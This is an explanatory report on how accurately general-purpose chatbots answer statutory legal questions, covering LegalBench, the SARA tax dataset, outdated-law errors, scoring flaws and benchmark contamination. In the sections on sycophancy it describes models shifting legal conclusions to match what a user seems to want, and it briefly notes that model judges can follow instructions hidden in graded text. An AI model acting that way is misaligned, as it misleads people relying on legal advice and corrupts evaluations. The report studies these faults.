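# How reliable general-purpose chatbots are on questions of statutory law

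## What a statutory question asks, and how an answer can fail

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted as a written text, such as a tax code, a tenancy act or an unemployment insurance law. A statutory question is one whose answer depends on such a text, applied to stated facts or to a named jurisdiction. Much of what people want to know about the law is statutory, such as whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit or how much notice an employer must give before dismissing someone.

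People now put these questions to general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which were not built specifically for law. Lawyers use them too, along with commercial legal research products that combine a language model (the program that generates a chatbot's text) with a legal database. Researchers have found that the accuracy of the answers ranges from very good to poor. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks tested.

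### The parts of a statute

Most modern statutes follow a similar layout. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives, recommends putting the general rule first, then exceptions and special rules, then definitions and, where needed, an effective date. The general rule states what a person must do if certain conditions are met. In a statute, "shall" requires an action, "may" permits it and "may not" forbids it. A term defined to "mean" A, B and C cannot also cover D, but one defined to "include" them can.

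A reader who relies on ordinary English can misread a term that a statute defines. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, gives the example of *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, in which an employee reported suspected securities violations to senior management and later sued over retaliation. Most people would call that employee a whistleblower, but the Dodd-Frank Act defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the employee had not done. The Supreme Court held that the statutory definition controlled. Exceptions also need careful reading, because they are often but not always directly below the rule they modify, and, as Killion points out, some have exceptions of their own.

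An answer can also fail by missing a cross-reference. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) builds a test for computers from simplified versions of a handful of sections of the US tax code. Even in that small extract, it counts 34 subsections that refer explicitly to another section and 44 that do so implicitly, by using a term such as "taxable income" without pointing to the section that defines it. A reader who has only the relevant paragraph may have no sign that anything is missing.

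### Rules and standards

Statutes also differ in how much they settle in advance. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable", which is a standard. Applying the rule requires only the car's speed, but applying the standard also requires a judgment about the road, the weather and the traffic. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards.

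Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum, and one of his examples shows why the text of a statute may not be enough to answer a question about it. In the example, the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and courts come to treat any apartment without heat as uninhabitable, whatever the other circumstances. The standard then contains a rule that appears only in the court decisions.

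If a statute sets a deadline of "within 30 days", a tester can check a chatbot's answer by counting. A deadline of "within a reasonable time" is much harder to test, because the chatbot has to predict what a court would decide, and two competent lawyers may predict differently. High scores on questions about fixed deadlines are therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles questions about open-ended standards.

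### From the text to an answer

Answering a statutory question takes four steps: find the provision, check that it was in force in the relevant place on the relevant date, match the facts to each of its conditions, and state the consequence. A chatbot can draw on three sources. The first is the text it was trained on, which stops at a cutoff date. The second is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection such as the web or a legal database and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. The third is whatever the user pastes into the conversation.

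Models do surprisingly badly at checking that a law is in force. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the civil code has required only text form since 1 January 2025. The earlier version required a handwritten signature, so a model that learned only that version would wrongly call the objection invalid. On 312 such questions, Prior and colleagues found that models relying on training alone did very poorly when the law had changed after their training cutoff. Web search helped unreliably, and it made models more likely to apply current law even when an older version governed. Retrieval that first identified the date of the facts, then supplied only the text in force on that date, helped on every type of question.

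Models often apply new law to cases governed by old law, even when they know the old law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, drew on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The old law generally still governs events before the change. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the facts and claims from a sample of cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. With their reasoning turned up, all nine scored above 70% where the new code governed and below 25% where the old law did. Yet they scored 88% or more when asked whether a given provision came from the code or its predecessor. A brief hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 24% to 42%, which suggests that much of its failure came from not using knowledge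 it already had.

Retrieval can make this kind of error harder to spot. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on French tax law. When the models had access to a collection that held only current law, they cited real articles in versions that did not apply, and averaged 2.7% correct. When the collection held every dated version, they averaged 98.3%. The models had already failed to answer these questions from memory, so the gap between the two collections is more informative than the low score, which is a poor guide to accuracy on tax questions in general.

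Pasting in the statute removes most of the searching, but only if the user pastes enough of it. An excerpt that leaves out the definitions, or that comes from an outdated website, can lead to a wrong answer even if the model reads it correctly.

### A worked example: the deposit

This example uses an invented statute with three short sections. A landlord must return the tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. A landlord who misses the deadline owes the tenant double the deposit. The tenancy ends when the tenant returns the keys.

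A tenant with a $1,500 deposit moves out on 1 June, returns the keys on 10 June and receives the money on 5 July. The landlord paid on time and owes nothing more, because the payment came 25 days after the keys were returned. If the tenant counts from the day they moved out, they get 34 days and wrongly believe that the landlord owes $3,000. Their arithmetic is correct, but they started from the wrong date because they read "ends" in its everyday sense instead of using the statute's definition.

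A single answer of "$3,000" shows only that the conclusion is wrong. Three other failures might have caused the error, and each needs its own test.

The answer may be unstable, changing when the same question is asked again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) defines stability as the share of repeated runs of an identical question that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favour one party, stability is 70%. A stable answer can still be wrong, since a chatbot that wrongly counts from 1 June in all 20 runs has a stability of 100%.

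An answer may be sycophantic, meaning here that the chatbot changes its assessment to suit what the user seems to want, although no relevant fact has changed. The answer should change if the tenant adds that the landlord took the keys back on 1 June, but not if the tenant adds only "I'm sure they owe me double". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar definition for factual questions, a change of answer in response to the user's opinion. Sycophancy can be harder to see in legal advice. According to *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on simulated consultations, a model may adopt the client's version of events as its premise and then build competent legal support on it. A tenant who writes "my tenancy ended on 1 June" has stated a legal conclusion as though it were a fact, and a chatbot that accepts it will arrive at $3,000 without any obvious flattery.

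Or the chatbot may have a party bias: it favours one class of party, here tenants, whoever is asking.

To tell these three faults apart, suppose the statute has a fourth section, which requires a tenant who disputes the landlord's deductions to object within 30 days after the tenancy ends. This tenant objects on 5 July, which is again day 25 counting from the return of the keys and day 34 counting from the departure. The same misreading now hurts the tenant. The table shows what a chatbot would answer if it had exactly one of the faults. The correct answer is "no" in every row.

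| Question | Misreads "ends" | Sycophantic | Favours tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant asks: did the landlord pay late? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord asks: did I pay late? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tenant asks: did I object late? | Yes | No | No |
| Landlord asks: did the tenant object late? | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row shows the answer that misled the tenant. It is the same in all three columns, so one wrong answer in a tenant's favour proves neither sycophancy nor party bias. A test for sycophancy changes who is asking but keeps the facts and the legal question the same, as in the first two rows. To test for party bias, the same person has to ask both questions, and only the side that the error would help changes. The first and third rows would work for this if a neutral person asked both questions.

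Real results are messier than the table, partly because answers are unstable. At 70% stability, two runs of the same text disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so asking once as the tenant and once as the landlord shows almost nothing. Each version needs many runs, and the test needs many pairs. The wording of the two versions must also match. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more sycophantic still when the user wrote in the first person. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examines whether a user's apparent identity alters the chance of a legally advantageous answer. Such an effect would be a separate fault, because the user need not have expressed any wish and the favoured group need not be a party such as tenants or employers.

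### How tests score the answers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer, the one counted as correct. Lawyers usually write the reference answers, or the testers take them from a court or an agency.

For yes-or-no questions many researchers also report an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

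F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer to 50 of 100 questions is "yes", and a chatbot answers "yes" to 60 of the 100, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80, its F1 score is 0.73 and its accuracy is 70%.

Those numbers look less impressive beside the score of a program that always answers "yes". Its recall is 1, and its precision is p, the proportion of questions whose true answer is "yes". Its F1 score is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.9. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) includes this baseline in a test on US unemployment insurance statutes. The baseline had an F1 score of 0.67, the same as the best standard retrieval system from an earlier study. The retrieval system was more accurate, at 66% against 50%, but its F1 score alone would not have shown how small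 its advantage was. Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If four in five true answers are "no", a program that always answers "no" is 80% accurate. Holzenberger and colleagues avoided the problem by writing two cases for each subsection, one to which it applies and one to which it does not.

Longer answers need a rubric, a list of points that experts write in advance and a grader marks one by one. For the deposit question, a rubric might give one point each for citing the 30-day limit, citing the penalty of double the deposit, counting from the return of the keys, and concluding that the landlord owes no penalty. A chatbot that says "no penalty" for a bad reason would lose points under this rubric, while accuracy would count its answer as right. But a rubric can also give too much credit. A chatbot that cites the limit and the penalty but counts from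 the wrong day and tells the tenant to demand $3,000 would still get two of the four points.

Expert graders also disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, reports a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Many newer tests use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Nagl found that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring these judges' marks into line with those of human graders. But model judges tend to give higher marks to long answers, their marks vary between runs, and they can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. Nagl also found no study that had checked whether they give fair credit to a defensible answer that differs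 from the reference. This gap matters for questions about standards, where such answers are common.

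## LegalBench: short legal tasks on which models now score nearly 90%

Tests with short answers avoid many of the problems of rubrics and model judges. LegalBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) released in 2023, consists mostly of tasks in which a model reads a short passage and replies with "yes", "no" or a label. The best models now get nearly 90% of it right. But few of its items resemble what a tenant or an employee would ask a chatbot.

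### Who built it, and what it contains

Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published a prototype of *LegalBench* with 44 tasks and asked lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) released a version with 162 tasks. Legal academics, practising lawyers and researchers who study law with computers wrote or supplied the tasks and became the paper's 40 authors. The organisers checked each submission for legal correctness.

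Many of the tasks are older datasets that the team cut into short questions. Others come from unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and contributors wrote the rest from scratch. The organisers sorted the tasks into six kinds of reasoning. Four follow the scheme US law students learn for exam answers: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts, and conclude. The table shows the number of tasks of each kind and two OpenAI models' average scores on them in 2023, in per cent.

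| Kind of reasoning | Tasks | What the model has to do | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal issue | 60.9 | 82.9 |
| Rule recall | 5 | State or recognise a rule, or its source, from memory | 46.3 | 59.2 |
| Rule conclusion | 12 | Give the outcome of some facts under a rule | 78.0 | 89.9 |
| Rule application | the same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome | 58.5 | 82.2 |
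| Interpretation | 118 | Find or classify something in a legal text | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identify the role that a passage or argument plays | 66.7 | 79.4 |

Almost three-quarters of the tasks test interpretation, and most of those concern contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. By the organisers' count, only three of the 162 tasks use statutory text. Two of these are tax problems that Holzenberger and colleagues had already published. A few other tasks depend on enacted rules but don't quote them at length, such as a set of questions about who qualifies for citizenship in different countries. A high LegalBench score is therefore mainly evidence that a model can read contracts.

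For most tasks, a program checks whether the model's label exactly matches the reference answer. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each class of answer. On a yes-or-no task, a model that always answers "no" therefore scores only 50%, however common that answer is. Tasks that can have several right answers at once use an F1 score. A calculation of tax owed counts as right if it is within 10% of the true amount.

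Rule application needs a human grader with legal training, who marks each explanation for correctness and for analysis. A correct explanation does not misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome, and contains no errors of logic or arithmetic. To pass on analysis, it must also make the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. An explanation that only repeats the rule and the facts and gives the right outcome is marked correct but fails on analysis. The scores in the table are for correctness.

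### Three items

The first item, which is statutory, asks the model to read a clause and decide whether it creates a private right of action, meaning that an ordinary person can sue to enforce it. One clause forbids employers to fire an employee because a creditor is collecting a debt from the employee's wages, and lets the employee sue within ninety days for twice the wages lost, so the expected answer is "yes". Another lets the state's attorney general seek an injunction. The expected answer is "no", because the attorney general is a public official. The contributors wrote 100 such clauses, half of each kind, drawing on state codes. They expected law students to be nearly perfect, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 90%.

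Another task concerns diversity jurisdiction, the power of US federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. In one example, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000 for legal malpractice. The expected answer to whether there is diversity jurisdiction is "no", because the sum is too small. GPT-3.5 answered "no" and mentioned the sum, but it added that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, when that is what makes them diverse. Its answer is correct if only the label is scored, but the human grader marked the explanation wrong.

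The gap between correct labels and correct explanations can be large. In the hardest version of the task, with two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3% on the labels, but only 6.7% of a sample of 30 explanations were free of errors. GPT-4 scored 90.5% on the labels, and 80.0% of its sampled explanations were free of errors. Many of GPT-3.5's correct labels therefore came from guesswork or from reasoning it could not put into words, which is little use to someone who wants to know why they can or cannot sue.

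The third item is a post from an online legal advice forum. The poster receives support from social services and wants to know why they have asked for twelve months of bank information. The model only has to decide whether the post discusses public benefits (the expected answer is "yes"). A chatbot user in that position would want to know whether the agency may demand the information, a statutory question that the task doesn't test.

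### Scores since 2023

The researchers tested 20 models in 2023, and GPT-4 had the highest average score in every kind of reasoning. It was weakest at recall, scoring 59.2% when it had to produce or recognise rules from memory, compared with 89.9% on conclusions, where the prompt normally supplied the rule. It scored 59.3% on the yes-or-no citizenship questions, where guessing would earn about 50%. These questions are probably the closest in LegalBench to asking a chatbot about a statute without pasting in the text.

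The scores for current models come from *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking published by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. The 13 October 2026 version covers 151 models. Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-3.5 has 64.37%. Vals had posted no newer version by 24 November, so models released since mid-October are missing.

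The order at the top means very little. LegalBench's 162 tasks have 563 items each on average, or about 91,000 in total. Even if Vals ran every item and counted them equally, the standard error of a score of 88.5% would be √(0.885 × 0.115 / 91,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Fable 5 leads Fable 5.1 by about half that, 0.05 points. The model in 50th place is less than five points behind the leader, and some newer models score below their predecessors. GPT 5.2, for example, has 82.76%, while GPT 5 has 86.02%. In its commentary of 1 October, Vals AI called the overall score "largely saturated", meaning that the leading models' scores are now too close to distinguish between them.

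Scores still differ by kind of reasoning. According to the same commentary, the best models get about 92% on issue-spotting and on conclusions, while the top score for rhetorical understanding is 84%. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged 89% on eight of the ten rhetorical tasks, but the other two lowered its average across all ten to 79.4%. In one, the model must identify what function a section of a court decision serves, and in the other, why a judge asked a particular question at a hearing. Both have six or more possible labels. If the same two tasks still lower models' scores, the weakness has little to do with whether a chatbot can say what a statute requires.

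Vals describes all six kinds of reasoning but does not list the tasks it runs or explain how it weights them. If every task counted equally, contracts would dominate the result. Vals may instead give each kind of reasoning equal weight, in which case five tasks on rule recall count for as much as 118 on interpretation. It reports a score of 64.37% for GPT-3.5, close to the 64.9% plain average of the model's five automatically scored categories in 2023 (leaving out rule application). Weighting those scores by the number of tasks gives 70.6%. This is weak evidence, because the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. It is also unclear how Vals grades rule application for 151 models, since the original method needs a person to read every explanation.

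### Rule 4 or Rule 5?

Vals illustrates the benchmark with an item that models answer in their own words: "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" These rules govern civil cases in US federal courts. The reference answer is Rule 4, which covers a defendant's first notice of a lawsuit. A GPT model answered Rule 4, while Claude Opus and Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, answered Rule 5, which covers serving and filing later papers.

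One answer marked "incorrect" looks less mistaken when read in full. It places the notice requirements primarily in Rule 5 and goes through that rule's parts, but then adds that Rule 4 covers serving a summons and complaint, the papers that start a case. The answer therefore includes the right rule, correctly described. The fault is the word "primarily", and whether that is wrong depends on which kind of notice the questioner meant. Vals AI concedes that the question is tricky and only implies notice of a suit. Other rules also require notice, such as Rule 23, which covers notice to members of a class action.

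This item therefore partly measures whether a model can guess what an unclear question means. That skill is useful in a chatbot, since people who are about to sue may well ask unclear questions, and an answer that starts with Rule 5 could point them to the wrong rule. But guessing the wrong meaning is a lesser failing than misstating the law, and right-or-wrong scoring treats the two alike. Rule 5 would be clearly wrong if the question were "Which rule governs how a defendant is first notified of a lawsuit?" Vals warns that the item is not representative, so it is not evidence that many of the others are unclear.

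### The missing 12%

The best model misses between 11% and 12% of LegalBench. Vals does not break these errors down, but the original paper suggests several sources.

Some of the tasks are hard. The merger tasks contain dense contract language, sometimes about 700 words of it, and have up to ten possible answers. GPT-4 averaged 47.8% on them. In the hearsay task, the model decides whether a piece of evidence is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-4 got 97% of the standard examples right, but only 45% of those in which the statement was offered for another purpose.

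Other items have a doubtful reference answer. In one of the merger examples printed in the *LegalBench* paper, the model must decide whether "knowledge" in an agreement means only what a person actually knew or also what they should have known. The reference answer includes what they should have known. But the passage supplied is a fragment about which events count as a "material adverse effect" on a company, and it never mentions knowledge, so a model can only guess. In another task, the model must name the company that investors are suing. The company appears throughout the excerpt as "KCS", but the reference answer is "Kansas City Southern". The contributors wanted official names, but a model that answers "KCS" has still identified the right company. Reference answers can also go out of date. If a country has changed its citizenship law since 2023, a model that answers according to the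 new law will lose marks.

A third source is answer format. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 3.9% on issue-spotting in 2023, far below chance. The researchers attributed this to blank or garbled output that their program could not match to any label. A similar problem may explain oddities in Vals's table, such as GPT 5 Nano scoring 50.13%, below the much older Llama 2 (7B) at 51.87%. Models at the top of the table probably lose few marks this way.

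If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 95%, and more than two-fifths of the leader's apparent errors could be errors in the test. If almost all the reference answers are right, the best models still get about one short item in nine wrong. Lawyers could check the reference answers without great expense by reading the items on which all the leading models agree with each other but disagree with the reference answer. Until someone does, 12% is an upper limit on how often the best model misjudges these items, provided that it did not learn the answers in advance.

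### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. It is legitimate for a model to have read the tax code, as a law student has. But a model that has seen the test questions with their answers may be repeating those answers, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a new question.

LegalBench lists 101 of its 162 tasks as coming from datasets that other researchers had already published. Another 29 were original to the project but already online, and only 32 were new to the web when the benchmark came out. The team then put the whole collection on a public website, so any model trained since 2023 could have all of it in its training data.

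Memorisation does not seem to explain most of the scores. GPT-4 did badly on the merger tasks, even though they were among those already published, and models that had memorised the whole answer key should score well above 88%. Memorisation could still have inflated scores by a few points, which would be enough to reorder the top fifty models and could account for part of the slow rise since 2024, when GPT-4o already scored 82.21%.

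Rewriting the items would be a better check for memorisation than arguing from the scores. If Sophia sues Ava for $84,000 instead of $34,000, the answer changes from "no" to "yes", and a model that has memorised the original will tend to get the new version wrong. Faulty items can also reveal memorisation. If a model reliably gives the reference answer to questions like the one about "knowledge", where the passage gives no grounds for any answer, the answers were probably in its training data. The same problem affects every legal test whose questions and answers are public, including tests built from past exams or published judgments. Private test sets reduce the risk, but they prevent outsiders from checking the reference answers, which they might want to do because even LegalBench contains faulty items.

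### What a high score leaves out

Even if the scores are entirely clean, they measure only part of what it takes to answer a statutory question. Most items include the relevant text, so the model doesn't have to find the provision or check that it is in force. It only has to match facts to conditions, and the contributors deliberately chose facts that match clearly.

One LegalBench task is to determine whether a sales call breaks the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a federal regulation. Its author used only clear violations and clear non-violations, and skipped some provisions because they were complex or referred to other laws. Another task is to determine whether a contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, or the common law, which governs services. It leaves out contracts that cover both, such as the sale of a bicycle with a promise to inflate its tyres every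 week. The paper acknowledges that such contracts sometimes lead to costly litigation. These choices are sensible for a test that needs one right answer per item, but they remove cross-references and borderline facts, two of the main reasons people need a lawyer to read a statute for them.

LegalBench also tests each kind of reasoning separately, while a real legal question needs several in a row, so a score of 92% on conclusion tasks does not mean a model would answer 92% of legal questions correctly. If an answer took four steps and a model got each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). The 72% is an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a strong model may notice an early mistake and correct it.

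LegalBench questions also differ from those people normally ask chatbots. In most of the original tasks, the prompt included one to nine solved examples, which chatbot users do not normally provide. The choice of examples made a big difference to the models of the time. On one task, swapping them changed a small open model's score by more than 20 points. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 scored up to 21 points higher on four of five tasks when the instructions used plain language instead of legal terminology, but much lower on the fifth. Current models may well be less sensitive to such changes. Even so, LegalBench does not test how they respond to a client who leaves out an important fact, misdescribes the tenancy or pushes for a particular answer.

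### What LegalBench is still good for

The results for individual tasks are more useful than the average. The project's website, Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, presents LegalBench as a guide to which types of task models can handle and which still need work. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 98.5% on identifying whether a forum post concerned immigration, but only 52.6%, barely better than guessing, on whether a post concerned courts. A legal aid office sorting enquiries by subject would have learned far more from those two scores than from any overall score, though it would still need to test the model on its own enquiries, as the LegalBench team advises.

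Some of the tasks also have practical uses. Legal scholars want to know how often state statutes let private citizens sue, but there are far too many statutes to read by hand. A model that classifies clauses reliably could do the first pass, with people checking a sample. A cheap model may be enough for bulk work like this. GLM Legal scores 86.23% in Vals's October table, 2.33 points behind Claude Fable 5, at less than a hundredth of the listed price.

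LegalBench is nearly too easy to measure further progress among the best models, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still includes it as one of two benchmarks for law. It remains a reasonable minimum requirement, because a model that often misreads a forty-word clause should not advise anyone on a whole act. The greater risk is that sellers will use a score near 90% to promote products that do different tasks. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, warn that legal benchmarks can be open to capture, dilution and abuse. In 2023, the LegalBench team described one such abuse, treating a good score as sufficient reason to deploy a system.

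## Applying a statute to stated facts: tax, bankruptcy and German case problems

LegalBench's tax problems come from SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a dataset that Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers have since tested successive generations of models on it. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases about taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model has to say whether a statement about the law follows from the facts. In the other 100, it has to calculate how much tax someone owes. The prompt normally includes the statute, so SARA mainly tests whether a model can apply a law it is given.

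### GPT-3 and the nonsense statutes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave 100 of the yes-or-no cases to the strongest GPT-3 model that OpenAI then offered. With the best prompt, it answered 71 correctly, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. The researchers left out the tax calculations because GPT-3 was too weak at arithmetic, but some of its mistakes did not involve numbers. In one case it correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother, but placed her under the paragraph for fathers, mothers and their ancestors instead of the next paragraph, which covers stepparents.

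The real tax code was clearly in GPT-3's training data, since GPT-3 could name eight of the nine SARA sections from their text alone. To rule out memory, the researchers wrote a program that generates statutes from nonsense words. In one of them, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or any frestes. Alexis is a portle, so subsection (c) applies to Alexis and subsection (b) does not, but GPT-3 answered that subsection (b) applied.

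GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on statutes as short as this one, and 69% of the time when each definition had four alternatives instead of two. Of its 2,272 errors in the runs with nonsense words, 2,204 were cases where it said a provision applied when it didn't. A chatbot with this tendency would tell people that they qualify for reliefs they cannot claim. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 100% on the shortest statutes but reached only 81% on the largest.

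### A tax bill, step by step

These numbers are now out of date, but one of SARA's tax calculations shows why the task is still worth setting. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses it as an example. Alice and Bob married on 3 February 2017 and file separate returns. That year Alice earned $39,212 and Bob had no income. The reference answer for Alice's tax is $6,621. The amounts below come from SARA's version of the tax code, which ignores inflation adjustments, so a real couple would have owed a different sum.

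| Step | Correct working | A likely slip | Answer after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Another section looks at the end of the year, so Alice counts as married | Missing the cross-reference and treating Alice as single | $6,706 |
| Standard deduction | $3,000 | | |
| Exemptions | $2,000 for Alice, plus $2,000 for Bob because they file separately and he had no income | Missing the special rule for a spouse without income | $7,181 |
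| Taxable income | $39,212 − $3,000 − $4,000 = $32,212 | | |
| Tax | $2,767.50 + 28% of the amount above $18,450 = $6,620.86 | Charging 28% on the whole $32,212 | $9,019 |

With LegalBench's 10% tolerance, only the last of these three answers would be marked wrong. Treating Alice as single is a legal mistake, but it changes the tax bill by just over 1%, because the lower tax rates for single people nearly offset the lost exemption for Bob. A tolerance meant to allow for rounding can therefore also allow answers that miss an exception, so SARA scores mean little without knowing the tolerance used.

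### What newer models score

The best recent models get about four in five of the tax calculations right to the exact dollar. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports 76 out of 100 for GPT-5. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% for GPT-5.1 and 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 10% for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of the yes-or-no cases correctly.

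Scores are higher with the 10% tolerance. In Sadowski and Chudziak's test, GPT-5 mini got 97%, though it got 88% in a single run scored at a 1% tolerance. In the same test, GPT-5.2 got only 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 18%, but both ran in their default settings and answered without reasoning step by step. Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with a medium amount of reasoning, and it got 73% on the stricter exact-dollar standard. Reasoning before answering can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

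Scoring errors can matter even more. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that LegalBench's scoring program for this task deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. When the true tax is zero, the program also rejects every whole-dollar answer, including the correct answer of zero. It accepted 8 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 96 answers before Xiao and Cai repaired it and 91 afterward. For GPT-6 Luna, the number of accepted answers rose from 9 to 87.

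Some SARA cases have remained hard for newer models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena et al., 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, mostly from 2025, on 35 of the tax calculations selected for their difficulty. The highest score was 44%, from OpenAI's o3, which wrote a computer program for each case. The highest score for direct answers was 41%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj et al., 2026), moved the statute out of the prompt and into a file that the model could search. This raised GPT-5.2's score, with reasoning switched off, from 30% to 60%, but the small open model Qwen3.5-35B used the search tool badly and fell from 34% to 11%.

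### Memory or reasoning

SARA has been online since 2020, and newer models were probably trained on it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by showing models an original SARA case among reworded versions and asking which one came from the dataset. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

The researchers then changed the numbers in the cases, the numbers in the statute, or both, and had a program compute the new answers. With both changed, ten of the twelve models did worse on the tax calculations. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 81% to 73%, GPT-5 from 80% to 74% and GPT-5.1 from 82% to 66%. With so few cases, a drop of six or eight points for one model could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in ten of the twelve. Memory therefore seems to have inflated the original scores somewhat, though the models kept most of their accuracy. This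 could happen even if the models had not memorised SARA's answers, because a model that knows the real tax code may use the amounts it remembers instead of the altered ones in the prompt. The same mistake would be a problem for anyone who asks about a recently amended law.

The drop was larger on yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 75%. That result is weaker evidence of memorisation, because many of the false statements in the new version were wrong by only 1% to 5% of the tax due, which may have made them harder to reject.

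### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy scores don't reflect the size of an error, which matters to a taxpayer. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated what it would cost a firm to be liable for a model's answers. They counted the full amount of any overpayment, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270, the average American's cost of filing, whenever the system declined to answer. GPT-5's direct answers cost $299 per return, more than declining every case would have, although three-quarters of them were right. Those of o3, which got 56 right, cost over $6,400. These estimates are rough because a few large mistakes dominate them.

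The costs fell sharply when the model translated the problem into a logic program and left the calculation to a computer. With this method, o3 got 75 answers right at a cost of $47 per return. GPT-5 did best when given a version of the statute already coded by hand, plus similar solved cases. It got 86 right and 9 wrong, declined 5, and cost about $16 per return. Part of the gain came from the refusals, because a program that fails to run gives no answer, whereas a model that replies directly nearly always produces a number.

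That readiness to answer is a particular danger when the facts are contradictory. Sadowski and Chudziak added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" to the case above and left in the statement that they file separately. The contradiction matters because the tax on a joint return would be below $5,000, but GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. Across 108 such contradictions, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of the time and usually gave the same figure as before. They did much better when a necessary fact was missing. When asked in a separate prompt whether the facts were consistent, the same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

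The experiment allowed only a number or a blank as the answer, and a chatbot in ordinary conversation might have mentioned the conflict. Even so, asking a chatbot to check the facts for gaps and contradictions before asking for a result takes little effort.

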